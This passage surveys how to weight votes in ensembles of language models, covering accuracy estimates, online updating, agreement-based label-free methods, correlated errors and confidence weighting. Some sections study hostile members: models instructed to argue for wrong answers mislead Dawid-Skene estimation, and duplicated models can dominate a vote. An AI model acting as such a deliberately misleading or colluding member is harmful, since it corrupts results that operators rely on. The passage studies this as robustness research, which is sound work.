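Weights affect the result only by determining which members can outvote the rest, so the ensemble's accuracy falls in steps as the estimates of its members' accuracies get further from the true values. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) show in *Stability of Weighted Majority Voting under Estimated Weights* that the true accuracies lie on the highest step, so small estimation errors usually do not lower the ensemble's accuracy.

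In their numerical examples, overestimating a member's accuracy tends to do more harm than underestimating it. If three members are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right with probability 0.896. If the operator underestimates one member's accuracy but still puts it above 50%, the rule remains a majority vote and the group's accuracy doesn't change. If the operator puts it above 94.1%, that member outvotes the other two together, and the group's accuracy drops to 0.8. On a test of ten questions, this happens whenever the member gets a perfect score, which it has an 11% chance of doing.

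Bai and colleagues also prove two results about averages. Write $\omega(x, p)$ for the accuracy of a vote whose weights come from the estimates *x* when the true accuracies are *p*, and let *P* stand for true accuracies that vary independently around the estimates $\hat p$. If the estimates are unbiased, in the sense that $\mathbb{E}[P] = \hat p$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\omega(\hat p, P)] = \omega(\hat p, \hat p).$$

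The operator can calculate the group's accuracy as if the estimates were exact, and the result will be right on average. This is because the estimates determine which patterns of votes give the correct group answer, and the probability of each pattern is a product with one factor per member, so averaging over *P* replaces each true accuracy with its estimate.

Knowing the true accuracies would still allow better weights. If each true accuracy lies within $d_i$ of its estimate, the average loss from not knowing them is limited:

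$$\mathbb{E}[\omega(P,P)] - \mathbb{E}[\omega(\hat p,P)] \le \frac{1-\omega(\hat p,\hat p)}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{d_i}{1-\hat p_i}.$$

In the seven-member example, if the estimates are 90% and 60% and each is within 5 percentage points of the truth, the loss is at most 5.5 percentage points. A sharper version of the bound lowers this to 4.0.

"Unbiased" here means that, among all members with the same estimate, the true accuracies average out to that estimate. Raw test scores fail this condition because the top scorers were partly lucky. If accuracies follow the beta distribution with *a* = 14 and *b* = 6, members with a perfect score on 25 questions have an average true accuracy of 86.7%. Shrunken estimates satisfy the condition exactly when the assumed distribution is right. An operator who uses raw scores will tend to overrate the best scorers and overestimate the accuracy of the vote.

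### One weight for many subjects

If a member's accuracy varies by subject, a single weight averages over those differences, and grading more questions does not fix this. Suppose half of the property manager's questions are legal and half are arithmetic. A legal specialist is right on 95% of the legal questions and 55% of the arithmetic questions, an arithmetic specialist is the reverse, and a generalist is right on 75% of both. All three average 75%, so they get equal weights, and their majority is right 86.4% of the time. With separate weights for each subject, the specialist in that subject decides the answer alone, and accuracy is 95%.

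Real models show the same pattern. *Online Mixture of Experts* (Liu and Etesami, 2025) measured nine open models on three datasets. Google's Gemma beat Mistral on common-sense questions (63% against 43%) but lost to it on BoolQ, a set of true-or-false questions (55% against 65%). Another model, Notus, was right on 26% of school mathematics problems and 4% of the BoolQ questions. Guessing would get about half of the BoolQ questions right, so most of Notus's answers there were probably unreadable rather than wrong. The formula would give Notus a weight of −3.2 on BoolQ, treating its votes as strong evidence for the opposite answer, although it may seldom have cast a vote.

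Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, tested nine small models on 1,560 questions and used half of them to set the weights. Log-odds weights raised the vote's accuracy from 63.0% to 73.0%, but the best single model scored 75.0%. With 780 graded questions, the standard error of each model's estimated accuracy is below 2 points, so sampling error cannot be the main reason the weighted vote fell short. The models gave the same wrong answers more often than they would if their errors were independent. A single weight per model also suits some questions poorly, since the model that led on school mathematics was among the weakest overall.

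Estimating a separate weight for each subject requires more grading, because each estimate rests on fewer questions. Splitting a test between two subjects raises the standard errors by about 40%. A compromise is to shrink a member's weight in each subject toward that member's overall weight instead of toward the group's.

Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2025) tested in *Best-of-∞* whether weights carry over to new questions, using two years of the AIME, an American mathematics competition. They had each model answer every problem many times and searched for the weights with which the ensemble got the most problems right. Weights from the 2024 problems, applied to the 2025 ones, gave an ensemble at least as good as its best member in 106 of 165 three-model combinations. In the other 59, the best member alone did better. This is a modest result given that both sets of problems come from the same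 exam, and the comparison does not show whether equal weights would have done any worse. With weights chosen on the 2025 problems themselves, their best ensemble scored 93.3% against 90.0% for the best model, a difference of one problem on a 30-problem exam.

Ali (2026), in *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*, tests whether one can predict which pairs of models are worth combining. For any pair, the share of questions that only the stronger model gets right exceeds the share that only the weaker one gets right by exactly the gap in their accuracies. The weaker model can therefore spoil more answers than it can correct, so adding it helps only if the vote makes the possible corrections at a higher rate than the possible errors. Ali estimated these two rates on one set of graduate-level questions and applied them unchanged elsewhere. The predicted and actual rankings of the gains had a correlation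 of 0.84 on the original set, 0.51 on a different set of science questions and 0.84 on digital forensics tasks. The ranking of pairs thus carried over fairly well, but this result doesn't show whether the best weights would too.

Reliability estimates fitted on one kind of question can be less accurate on another kind than always saying 50%. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) corrects the estimated probability that an individual answer is right, then scores it by its mean squared error, where always saying 50% would score 0.25. On the exam questions of MMLU, the uncorrected estimates scored 0.233. A correction by topic lowered the error to 0.127 when fitted on other MMLU questions and to 0.142 when fitted on a harder version of MMLU, but raised it to 0.432 when fitted on PopQA, a set of factual questions. The paper tested estimates for single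 answers rather than weights for ensemble members, but those weights depend on the same kind of estimate. An operator whose questions change should grade some of the new ones before relying on old weights.

### Updating the weights after every question

If the right answer becomes known after each vote, the operator can skip the separate test and adjust the weights along the way. Littlestone and Warmuth's Weighted Majority algorithm, published in 1989, does this for questions with two options:

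1. Give every member a weight of 1.
2. For each question, add up the weights behind each answer and choose the answer with the larger total.
3. When the right answer is known, multiply the weight of every member that was wrong by a fixed factor β between 0 and 1, such as ½.
4. Go on to the next question with the new weights.

Suppose the best of the *n* members makes *L* mistakes over the whole sequence. Then the number of mistakes *M* that the vote makes satisfies

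$$M \le \frac{\log n + L\log(1/\beta)}{\log\frac{2}{1+\beta}},$$

which for β = ½ is about $2.41\,(L + \log_2 n)$. The proof takes a few lines. Whenever the vote is wrong, at least half of the total weight was behind the wrong answer, so the total shrinks to at most (1 + β)/2 of what it was. It started at *n*, so after *M* mistakes it is at most $n\left(\frac{1+\beta}{2}\right)^M$. But the best member alone still has weight $\beta^L$, and the total cannot be smaller than that. Taking logarithms gives the bound.

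This argument holds however the members behave, even if they share mistakes, collude or change from one question to the next. But the algorithm needs the right answer to every question, and a property manager who had a lawyer check every lease to get those answers would have little need for the models.

The guarantee is also weak in ordinary conditions. If the best of seven members makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 questions, the vote may make up to 248. No deterministic rule can guarantee fewer than twice the best member's mistakes in the worst case. Suppose one member always answers yes, another always answers no, and an opponent picks the correct answer after seeing the vote. The vote is then wrong every time, while the better member is wrong at most half the time. Littlestone and Warmuth also analyzed a randomized version, which follows one member chosen with probability proportional to its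 weight. With β = 0.9, it makes at most about 125 mistakes on average in the seven-member example, provided the opponent cannot see which member is chosen before picking the correct answer.

Because each mistake multiplies a member's weight by β, the weights drift far from log-odds weights. After 1,000 questions, two members that are both right 90% of the time will typically differ by about ten mistakes. With β = ½, the luckier member then has about a thousand times the other's weight. That member alone decides the vote, so the ensemble's accuracy is 0.9, compared with 0.933 for the log-odds vote in the seven-member example.

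Liu and Etesami point out that earlier online methods converge to the best single member even when a committee would be more accurate, and they try to fix this. In their setting, all members answer each question and a scorer marks every answer. They aim to keep regret low, where regret is the total shortfall in accuracy compared with the best voting rule that could be used if the members' accuracies were known. Unlike Littlestone and Warmuth, they assume that each member has a fixed accuracy and errs independently.

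One of their two algorithms keeps the votes equal and removes members. It starts with all *N* members and tracks a confidence interval for each one's accuracy. When one member's interval lies wholly below another's, the algorithm drops the lowest-ranked members if the committee would do at least as well without them. If the members' accuracies differ by at least $\tilde\epsilon$, its regret after *T* questions grows no faster than $N\log T/\tilde\epsilon^2$. The other algorithm keeps all the members and recalculates their weights after each question, using the upper end of each confidence interval. Its regret grows no faster than $\sqrt{NT\log T}$ under an extra assumption about the estimates, and without that assumption the bound is larger by a factor of about $2^N$. For both algorithms, the average regret per question goes to zero.

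The results with language models are less impressive than the theory. On school mathematics, the weighted vote of nine models reached 92.7%, compared with 60.4% for the rival learning method. But Microsoft's phi-4, one of the nine, scores 92.7% by itself, so the algorithm had in effect learned to follow phi-4. On common-sense questions, the elimination method picked three of five models and reached 81.0%, the same score the paper lists for a run in which the best committee was a single model. There is some sign of a real gain on BoolQ, where a weighted vote of five models scored 73.5% and phi-4 alone scored 71.6%. With all nine models, the best possible weights would have given 76.3%, but after 1,000 questions the algorithm had reached only 67.5%, less than phi-4 alone. Liu and Etesami compare their methods with other learning algorithms but not with an equal-weight vote by the same models,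 so the experiments do not establish how much the learned weights add.

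## Inferring weights from agreement when models share mistakes

Graded questions are expensive because somebody has to find the right answers, while ungraded ones cost almost nothing. The property manager can send a thousand old leases to all seven models and record how often each pair agrees. She can estimate each model's accuracy from these agreement rates if the models err independently, but shared mistakes can make poor models look excellent.

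### Accuracy from agreement rates

Two members agree on a two-option question when both are right or both are wrong. With independent errors, members *i* and *j* therefore agree at the rate

$$a_{ij} = p_i p_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j), \qquad\text{or}\qquad 2a_{ij}-1 = (2p_i-1)(2p_j-1).$$

The quantity 2*p* − 1 is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect member. Three members have three agreement rates, which is enough to solve for their three accuracies:

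$$(2p_1-1)^2 = \frac{(2a_{12}-1)(2a_{13}-1)}{2a_{23}-1}.$$

In the example with two members at 90% and five at 60%, the strong members agree with each other on 82% of questions, a strong and a weak member agree on 58%, and two weak members agree on 52%. For the strong pair and one weak member, the formula gives 0.64 × 0.16 / 0.16 = 0.64 for a strong member. The square root, 0.8, corresponds to an accuracy of 90%.

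Inferring weights from agreement takes many questions when members are weak. Two weak members agree only 2 percentage points more often than two fair coins would, and an agreement rate measured on 100 questions has a standard error of 5 points. Reducing that error to half a point takes 10,000 questions.

### Dawid-Skene estimation

The standard method comes from a 1979 paper by the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene. Their model treats the right answers as unknowns and estimates them together with the members' accuracies. In the full version, each member has a table of probabilities, called a confusion matrix, with an entry for every combination of right answer and given answer. It can represent a model that says yes too readily. The "one-coin" version has a single accuracy per member. A procedure called expectation-maximization fits it as follows:

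1. Take the majority answer to each question as provisionally right.
2. Estimate each member's accuracy as the share of questions on which it gave the provisional answer.
3. From these accuracies, use Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each option is on each question.
4. Re-estimate each member's accuracy as the average probability of the answers it gave.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the estimates settle.

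In the seven-member example with an unlimited supply of questions, step 2 estimates the strong members' accuracy at 83.6% and the weak members' at 66.4%. These estimates differ from the true accuracies because the majority is sometimes wrong and includes each member's own vote. They make a strong vote worth 2.4 weak votes, which raises the group's accuracy from 0.866 to 0.925. The next round's estimates are 87.0% and 62.0%, which make a strong vote worth 3.9 weak votes and raise the group's accuracy to 0.933, the best that any weights can achieve.

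With only three members, the procedure can fail even when none of them is hostile. In *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*, Stan and Napoletano (2026) ran the one-coin version on three language models that judged 1,500 claims in each of three runs. It estimated one model's accuracy at 99.8% and matched that model's judgment in all 4,500 cases. Those judgments were right 65.9% of the time, compared with 73.4% for the majority vote.

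### Ai and colleagues' label-free weights

Ai and colleagues, whose formula gives the best weights for *K* options when accuracies are known, also propose three methods that don't require known answers. All three start from how often each pair of members agrees.

OW-L (for "optimal weight, learned") searches for the accuracies that best reproduce the observed agreement rates, by least squares. For *K* options, the agreement rate it tries to match is

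$$a_{ij} = p_i p_j + \frac{(1-p_i)(1-p_j)}{K-1}.$$

It then puts the fitted accuracies into the optimal weight formula.

Inverse Surprising Popularity (ISP) skips the accuracies. It reverses a rule for human crowds, published in 2017 by the psychologist Drazen Prelec and colleagues, that picks the answer with more votes than one would predict from the other votes. ISP makes the prediction for each member *i* as if every other member *j* had given a different answer from its actual answer $a_j$:

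$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_i \mathbf{1}[a_i = s] \;-\; \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i \sum_{j\neq i} \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{a\neq a_j} P(A_i = s \mid A_j = a).$$

The option with the highest score wins. With two options, the formula reduces to something much simpler: a weighted vote in which each member's weight is its average rate of agreement with the others. (Prelec's rule becomes a vote weighted by the average rate of *dis*agreement, which explains why Ai and colleagues find it worse than an equal-weight vote for independent members.)

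These weights vary little. In the seven-member example, a strong member agrees with the others 62% of the time on average and a weak one 54%, a ratio of 1.15. A strong vote must be worth more than 1.5 weak votes to change any result, so ISP gives the same winners as an equal-weight vote.

OW-I treats ISP's answers as provisionally correct, scores each member against them, and uses the scores in the optimal weight formula. In this example, OW-I is the same as the first round of Dawid-Skene estimation.

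Ai and colleagues tested the three methods on an ensemble of GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4. The models predicted which response people prefer in about 56,000 pairs of chatbot responses from UltraFeedback and answered about 110,000 four-option questions from MMLU. They also predicted whether a mother would listen to the next automated health call, using 11,785 records from ARMMAN, an Indian charity.

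| Accuracy (%) | UltraFeedback | MMLU | ARMMAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight vote | 72.2 | 89.3 | 85.2 |
| ISP | 73.3 | 90.0 | 85.8 |
| OW-L and OW-I | 73.7 | 90.4 | 85.8 |
| Dawid-Skene | 73.1 | 90.1 | 85.5 |
| Best single model | 73.1 | 91.0 | 85.3 |

The gains over the equal-weight vote are 0.5 to 1.5 points, and on MMLU the best model alone does better than any of the votes. Testing with four members also favors weights, because an equal-weight vote can tie. In Ai and colleagues' simulation of four independent members who are right 60% to 90% of the time, two-option votes split two to two on 21% of questions, and the equal-weight vote breaks these ties at random. ISP raises accuracy in the simulation from 85.1% to 90.5%, and the whole gain comes from breaking ties, since its weights never overturn a three-to-one majority. The gain should be smaller in ensembles with an odd number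 of members.

The methods help more when some members are weak. Ai and colleagues took a stronger and a weaker model from each of four families and tried all 16 combinations on each dataset. OW-L beat the equal-weight vote in 47 of 48 cases, by up to 14.2 points. In the remaining case, on ARMMAN, it scored 74.5% even though the ensemble contained Qwen2.5-14B, which is right about 85% of the time by itself. OW-L had the same score in two other ensembles, and the only models common to all three were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Phi-4-mini, so it had probably learned to follow one of those two.

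### Two explanations for the same agreement

The formula for three members gives the square of 2*p* − 1, and a square has two roots. The strong member in the example is right either 90% of the time or 10% of the time. Replacing every $p_i$ by $1-p_i$ leaves every agreement rate unchanged:

$$(1-p_i)(1-p_j) + p_i p_j = a_{ij}.$$

More data does not resolve the ambiguity, because different accuracies can produce the same patterns of votes at the same frequencies. If the two answers are equally common, this is true of a group with accuracies of 90% and 60% and a group with accuracies of 10% and 40%. The same votes fit the second group if the correct answer to every question is reversed. Label-free methods choose between the two explanations by assuming that members are mostly better than chance, or by starting from the majority vote, which has the same effect.

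Stan and Napoletano measured what happens when that assumption fails by instructing two of their three models to argue for wrong answers. When Dawid-Skene estimation started from the majority vote, it converged on a solution that treated the hostile pair as reliable, with an accuracy of 0.175. When it started from the opposite of the majority vote, it converged on the opposite solution, with an accuracy of 0.825. The two solutions differed on every question, so their accuracies add up to 1, and the votes provide no evidence for choosing the better one.

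A few questions with known answers can show which of two complete solutions is better. If one solution is right 82.5% of the time and the other 17.5%, the one that gets more of nine graded questions right has about a 99% chance of being the better one. Choosing between two solutions takes far fewer graded questions than estimating each member's accuracy. But the test works only if the hostile members are already misbehaving on those nine questions.

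The symmetry disappears when there are more than two options, because independent members that are always wrong spread their votes over several wrong answers and so agree less often than good members do. This protects the estimate only if the hostile members do not coordinate. Stan and Napoletano's label-free estimate was right 0.1% of the time on four-option MMLU questions when two of the three members were hostile. It matched a hostile member's vote on all 1,500 questions.

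### How many independent votes an ensemble has

Everything so far assumes that honest members err independently. Let *r* be the average correlation between two members' errors, where 0 means independent and 1 means that they always err together. The effective number of independent votes is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

The formula comes from survey statistics. An average over *n* equally correlated measurements has the same variance as an average over $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent ones. Seven members with *r* = 0.2 have 7/2.2, or about 3.2, effective votes. As the ensemble grows, the effective number of votes approaches 1/*r*, so no ensemble with *r* = 0.2 can have more than five.

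Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured *r* for nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their average error correlation was 0.391, which gives 2.18 effective votes. Individual pairs ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. The vote was right on 72.0% of questions and the best single model on 71.8%. A simulation of independent members with the same error rates, adjusted for the difficulty of each question, predicted about 94%. On two similar datasets, the vote scored 6.5 and 2.5 points below the best model.

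Kohli takes the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer and deliberately includes many questions on which the annotators disagreed. Some of the shared "mistakes" may therefore be defensible readings. But the nine models also had only 2.0 effective votes on RewardBench, where they choose the better of two responses. Kohli also cites a study of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues (2025), in which models agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time on some benchmarks.

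Turkmen and colleagues calculate how far shared mistakes limit an ensemble of any size. In their model, each member has a hidden score on each question, made up of a common part, the same for all members, and a part of its own. It errs when the score falls below a threshold. If every member has accuracy α and any two scores have correlation ρ, the error rate of even the best voting rule approaches

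$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

as members are added, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. With a large enough ensemble the members' own parts average out, but on a question whose common part is bad enough, most members still err. For members that are right 80% of the time and ρ = 0.5, the error rate never falls below 11.7%. Seven independent members of the same accuracy already get it down to 3.3%. (Here ρ is the correlation between hidden scores, which is usually larger than the correlation *r* between the errors themselves.)

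To choose models when the number of calls is limited, Turkmen and colleagues start with the most informative one, then repeatedly add the model whose answers give the most information about the right answer, given those of the models already chosen. On medical questions, MMLU and film reviews, this beat choosing the most accurate models at the same number of calls. The procedure needs graded questions, because we can't tell from agreement alone whether models share knowledge or mistakes.

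Ai and colleagues' results show the same problem. With correct weights, adding an independent member never lowers accuracy. Yet OW-I was less accurate with all eight of their models than with the four stronger ones alone, falling from 73.7% to 72.4% on UltraFeedback and from 90.4% to 88.6% on MMLU. Either the errors were dependent, the estimated weights were poor, or both, since dependent errors tend to make the estimates worse.

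### How a block of similar models gains weight

Two members that agree on 82% of questions may be independent and each right 90% of the time, or they may each be right only 60% of the time and share mistakes, with an error correlation of 0.625. Their agreement with a third member can distinguish the two cases, but only if that member is independent of both.

Suppose all seven members are right 80% of the time, but three of them are the same model under different product names and always give identical answers. The ensemble then has five independent votes, and counting the three copies as one gives an accuracy of 0.942. An equal-weight vote counts them three times, which lowers the accuracy to 0.881 because all four other members must be right to outvote the copies when they are wrong.

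Dawid-Skene estimation makes this worse. The majority agrees with the copies unless the other four are unanimous against them, so step 2 estimates the copies' accuracy at 92% and the others' at 76%. With the resulting weights, the copies outvote the other four combined. The next round raises the copies' estimated accuracy to 99%, and it then approaches 100%, because the method treats members as independent, and independent members can agree on every question only if they are always right or always wrong. The ensemble now always gives the copies' answer, so its accuracy is 0.8.

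OW-L has the same flaw. Fitted to these agreement rates, it estimates the copies' accuracy at about 98% and the others' at 72%, so the copies again decide every question. ISP also gives each copy more weight than any other member (0.79 against 0.68), but the difference is too small to change any result, so its accuracy stays at 0.881. Such a block can arise without bad intent, although an attacker can also create one on purpose.

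Knowing the true accuracies doesn't solve the problem. All seven members are right 80% of the time, so their log-odds weights are equal and the vote is right with probability 0.881. Each weight is correct for its member alone, but adding the weights overcounts the three copies. One vote from an 80% member multiplies the odds by 4, so the formula multiplies them by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 for the three copies, although the second and third add no evidence.

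### Weights that correct for shared mistakes

In the three-copy example, giving each copy a third of a vote restores the accuracy of 0.942. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, generalize this kind of correction. They study "judges", language models that assess other models' output, but the mathematics is the same for any yes-or-no vote. An Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets, gives each pair of members a number for how strongly they tend to vote alike. Let $J_i$ be 1 if member *i* votes yes and 0 if it votes no. The log odds of yes are then

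$$b + \sum_i c_i J_i + \sum_{i<j} d_{ij} J_i J_j.$$

If pairs of members are linked in the same way whichever answer is right, every $d_{ij}$ is zero and the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights $c_i$ that account for the links. If the links depend on which answer is right, the pair terms remain and a weighted vote is no longer the best rule.

Balasubramanian and colleagues give an extreme example of the second case. Each member votes yes half the time whatever the right answer is, so its vote alone carries no information. But the members tend to vote the same way, whether yes or no, when the right answer is yes, and they split about evenly when it is no. A rule that answers yes when the vote is lopsided and no when it is close becomes nearly perfect as members are added, while a rule that assumes independence gets no information from the votes. They also prove that a gap between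 the two kinds of rule can remain even when every member is better than chance.

The method needs no known answers. Like Dawid-Skene estimation, it alternates between estimating the answers and estimating the model's parameters, which here are the weights and links. It has more to estimate than Dawid-Skene because each pair of members has a link. Ten members have 45 links, or 90 if the links depend on the right answer. Amazon Science's *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (August 2026) reports results for ten models on three tasks.

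| Accuracy | Equal-weight vote | Weights that assume independence | Best correlation-corrected rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of search results | 0.804 | 0.820 | 0.912 |
| Toxicity | 0.695 | 0.694 | 0.792 |
| Quality of summaries | 0.561 | 0.737 | 0.806 |

These gains of 7 to 10 points over the ordinary weights are much larger than those in Ai and colleagues' main test. They are probably somewhat inflated, because Amazon Science reports the best of several corrected variants for each task. They also appeared only when there were enough questions and models to estimate the links. CARE, another method that models correlated judges, reduced aggregation error by up to 25% in *From Many Voices to One*.

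Kohli is more pessimistic, concluding that no weighting scheme can overcome the correlation. Dawid-Skene estimation and accuracy weights closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual vote and the ideal of independent members, even with access to the right answers. But both methods assume independence, so the experiment doesn't rule out methods that model the correlation between members.

How much reweighting can help depends on how the error correlation is spread across pairs of members. In the three-copy example, the average correlation over all 21 pairs is 0.143, and the formula gives 3.8 effective votes. Reweighting raises this to five because the correlation is concentrated among the three copies, which the operator can count as one vote. If all pairs were equally correlated and all members equally accurate, there would be no such group to discount, and equal weights would be best.

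Positive weights also cannot change a unanimous vote. Kohli's nine models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 questions and wrong on 29 (9%) of those. A method that uses only the votes cannot distinguish these 29 questions from the 290 that the models answered correctly.

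## Weighting votes by confidence

Weights estimated from graded questions or from agreement rates are the same for every answer a model gives. But a model that is right 80% of the time overall may be almost certain to be right on one question and no better than chance on another. An operator who can tell these cases apart can give each vote its own log-odds weight, based on the probability that the answer is right.

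Suppose seven members vote on two-option questions. Each is right with probability 0.95 on half of the questions and 0.65 on the other half, for an average of 0.80. The questions that are hard for one member are unrelated to those that are hard for the others. An equal-weight vote is then right with probability 0.967, as before. Giving confident answers (0.95) a weight of 2.944 and doubtful ones (0.65) a weight of 0.619 raises this to 0.988, which cuts the error rate from 3.3% to 1.2%.

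The gain disappears if all seven members find the same questions hard. Every vote then has weight 2.944 on an easy question and 0.619 on a hard one, so weighting never changes the winner, and both rules are right on 90.0% of questions. Weighting by confidence can improve a vote only if confidence differs between the members' answers to the same question.

### Stated, computed and probed confidence

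The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for a number along with its answer. This works with any model, but the numbers tend to be too high. The three models that Stan and Napoletano tested on factual claims stated an average confidence of 0.83 and were right 73% of the time. Weighting their votes by stated confidence gave an accuracy of 73.2%, compared with 73.4% for the equal-weight vote. When three members all have weights around 0.83, a lone dissenter almost never outweighs the other two, so the weights could rarely change the result.

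A second kind of confidence comes from the probabilities that a model computes as it writes. Language models generate text in short pieces called tokens and assign a probability to every possible next token. The response probability is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the *m* tokens in the response to a question *q*:

$$\left(\prod_{t=1}^{m} p(x_t \mid q, x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)^{1/m}.$$

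This measures how predictable the wording was to the model, which is only loosely related to whether the answer is right. P(True) is a more direct measure. The operator shows the model its own answer, asks it to rate the answer as 0 (wrong) or 1 (right), and records the probability the model assigns to the token "1". Two answers that would both receive a 1 can have different scores, such as 0.97 and 0.71.

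The third kind of confidence comes from a model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute while it processes text. The operator collects activations from many answers already known to be right or wrong and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart. The probe's output on a new answer serves as the confidence. This method requires access to the activations, which companies that sell models over the internet do not usually provide.

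### Voting over many samples from one model

Much of the research on confidence weighting uses an ensemble made up of one model sampled repeatedly. The equal-weight version, which takes the most common answer among the samples, is known as self-consistency. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, give sample *i*, with confidence $c_i$, the weight

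$$w_i = \frac{e^{c_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{c_j/T}}.$$

The temperature *T* controls how much differences in confidence affect the weights. A sample with confidence 0.95 has 1.35 times the weight of one with confidence 0.65 when *T* is 1, and about 20 times the weight when *T* is 0.1. A very high temperature gives an equal-weight vote, and a temperature near zero gives almost all the weight to the most confident sample. Taubenfeld and colleagues tuned *T* for each model and each kind of confidence on a tenth of the questions.

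They tested nine open models, with 2 to 123 billion parameters, on about 17,000 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The table gives averages over models and datasets.

| Confidence signal | Equal-weight samples needed to match 10 weighted ones | Relative gain in accuracy with 10 samples | Right answer more confident than wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, 0 or 1 | 11.1 | 0.2% | 52.2% |
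| Stated, 0 to 100 | 14.4 | 0.4% | 56.1% |
| Response probability | 14.6 | 0.8% | 59.0% |
| P(True) | 18.6 | 1.1% | 62.3% |

Weighting votes by P(True) gives the same accuracy as an equal-weight vote with 46% fewer samples. With the same number of samples, it raises accuracy by only about 1%. The reduction in samples is large because, beyond ten samples, accuracy rises so slowly that an equal-weight vote needs many more samples to gain that 1%.

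A confidence signal is calibrated if, for example, answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. After rescaling, the 0-or-1 rating had the smallest calibration error of the four signals, yet it helped the vote least. A signal that only separates easy questions from hard ones can be perfectly calibrated and still give every answer to a question the same weight. Taubenfeld and colleagues therefore took pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question and counted how often the right one had the higher confidence. This measure, in the last column, ranks the signals in the same order as their benefit to the vote. Even P(True) is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

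Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found no reliable benefit from weighting votes. The study used open models with up to 32 billion parameters, half of which wrote out long chains of reasoning before answering, and drew eight samples per question. Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting the samples, based on signals such as token probabilities, probes, response length and the number of hedging words like "maybe". None of the 280 comparisons with the equal-weight vote, across eight models and five benchmarks, showed a significant improvement after correction for the number of tests. The weighted and equal-weight votes differed in only 1.5% of cases. In those cases the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time, an overall gain of about 0.2 percentage points.

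The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Althoubi's benchmarks have between 83 and 500 problems, so a 1% gain is at most five problems, which is hard to distinguish from chance. Weights also have fewer errors to correct when the models reason. In Althoubi's tests of two Qwen3 models, turning on reasoning mode reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right from 36.9% to 13.6%. But the remaining errors were more alike. On the competition problems of MATH-500, two wrong samples from the smaller model gave the same wrong answer 51% of the time with reasoning and 38% without it.

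Althoubi also found that in the smaller Qwen3 model, a high probability on the answer token was a sign of a right answer with reasoning off but of a wrong answer with reasoning on. The larger model did not show this reversal. One likely explanation for the reversal is that the chain of reasoning has already settled the model's answer before the answer token, so the probability reflects how firmly the answer is settled.

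Confidence scores also transfer poorly between models. Althoubi fitted a combination of six signals to Google's Gemma 3 and applied it to another model family, Olmo 3. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.343, compared with 0.097 for a combination fitted to Olmo 3. This is a minor problem for repeated samples from one model, because their scores are on the same scale, but in an ensemble of different models, a 0.9 from one member may mean something quite different from a 0.9 from another.

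These results concern only weights. *Confidence-Weighted Token Set Cover for Early Hypothesis Pruning in Self-Consistency* (2025) instead uses confidence to stop generating unpromising samples early, to save computation.

### When more samples do not help

As the number of samples grows, the share of each answer approaches the probability of sampling it. A weighted vote then settles on the answer with the largest product of probability and average weight. If the right answer appears in 20% of samples and a wrong one in 40%, the right answer wins only if its samples have on average more than twice the weight, however many samples are drawn.

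Di, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-Majority*, turn this into a theorem. In their setting, a separate scoring model rates each answer between 0 and 1, and an increasing function *w* converts the score into a weight. The system may submit *k* answers, and only the best of them counts. Suppose the model produces the right answer with probability 1/*C*, where

$$C \ge 1 + 2k\,\frac{w(1)}{w(1/2)}.$$

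Then there is a case in which the submitted answers fall short of the best one by at least a quarter of a point on average whenever there are at least $9C\log(2k+2)$ samples. This holds even if the scores are perfect, and it applies to the equal-weight vote, for which *w* is constant.

The proof constructs such a case with *k* = 1 and the weight equal to the score, so *C* must be at least 5. The right answer appears in one-fifth of the samples and scores 1, while a half-right answer appears in the other four-fifths and scores 0.5. Their weighted shares are 0.2 and 0.4, so the half-right answer wins, and more samples make this more certain. An equal-weight vote also favors the half-right answer. A rule that picked the highest-scoring answer would succeed as soon as the right answer appeared once.

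The theorem shows that such cases exist for any fixed weight function, but it doesn't show that they are common. Picking the highest-scoring answer has the opposite weakness, because if the scoring model makes mistakes, more samples give it more chances to overrate a wrong answer. Di and colleagues combine the two ideas in a rule called Best-of-Majority, which drops every answer whose share of the samples is below a threshold and then picks the highest-scoring answer that remains. They prove that no rule has a better worst case, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

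With 500 samples per problem from a small Qwen3 model on MATH-500, the equal-weight vote was right on 86.4% of problems and the highest-score rule on 83.6%. Best-of-Majority scored between 86.0% and 87.4%, depending on the threshold, so at its best threshold it solved only five more of the 500 problems than the equal-weight vote.

### CP-WBFT and its six "Byzantine" members

Some researchers propose confidence weighting as a defence against faulty members. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, present a method called CP-WBFT, short for "confidence probe-based weighted Byzantine fault tolerance". They report that it works with seven members of which six are Byzantine, far beyond the classical limit of fewer than one-third. The members sit on a network and can see the answers and confidence of their neighbours. The rule has two stages:

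1. Each member adopts the answer of a neighbour that is more confident than itself.
2. The group picks the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence. The number of supporters only breaks ties.

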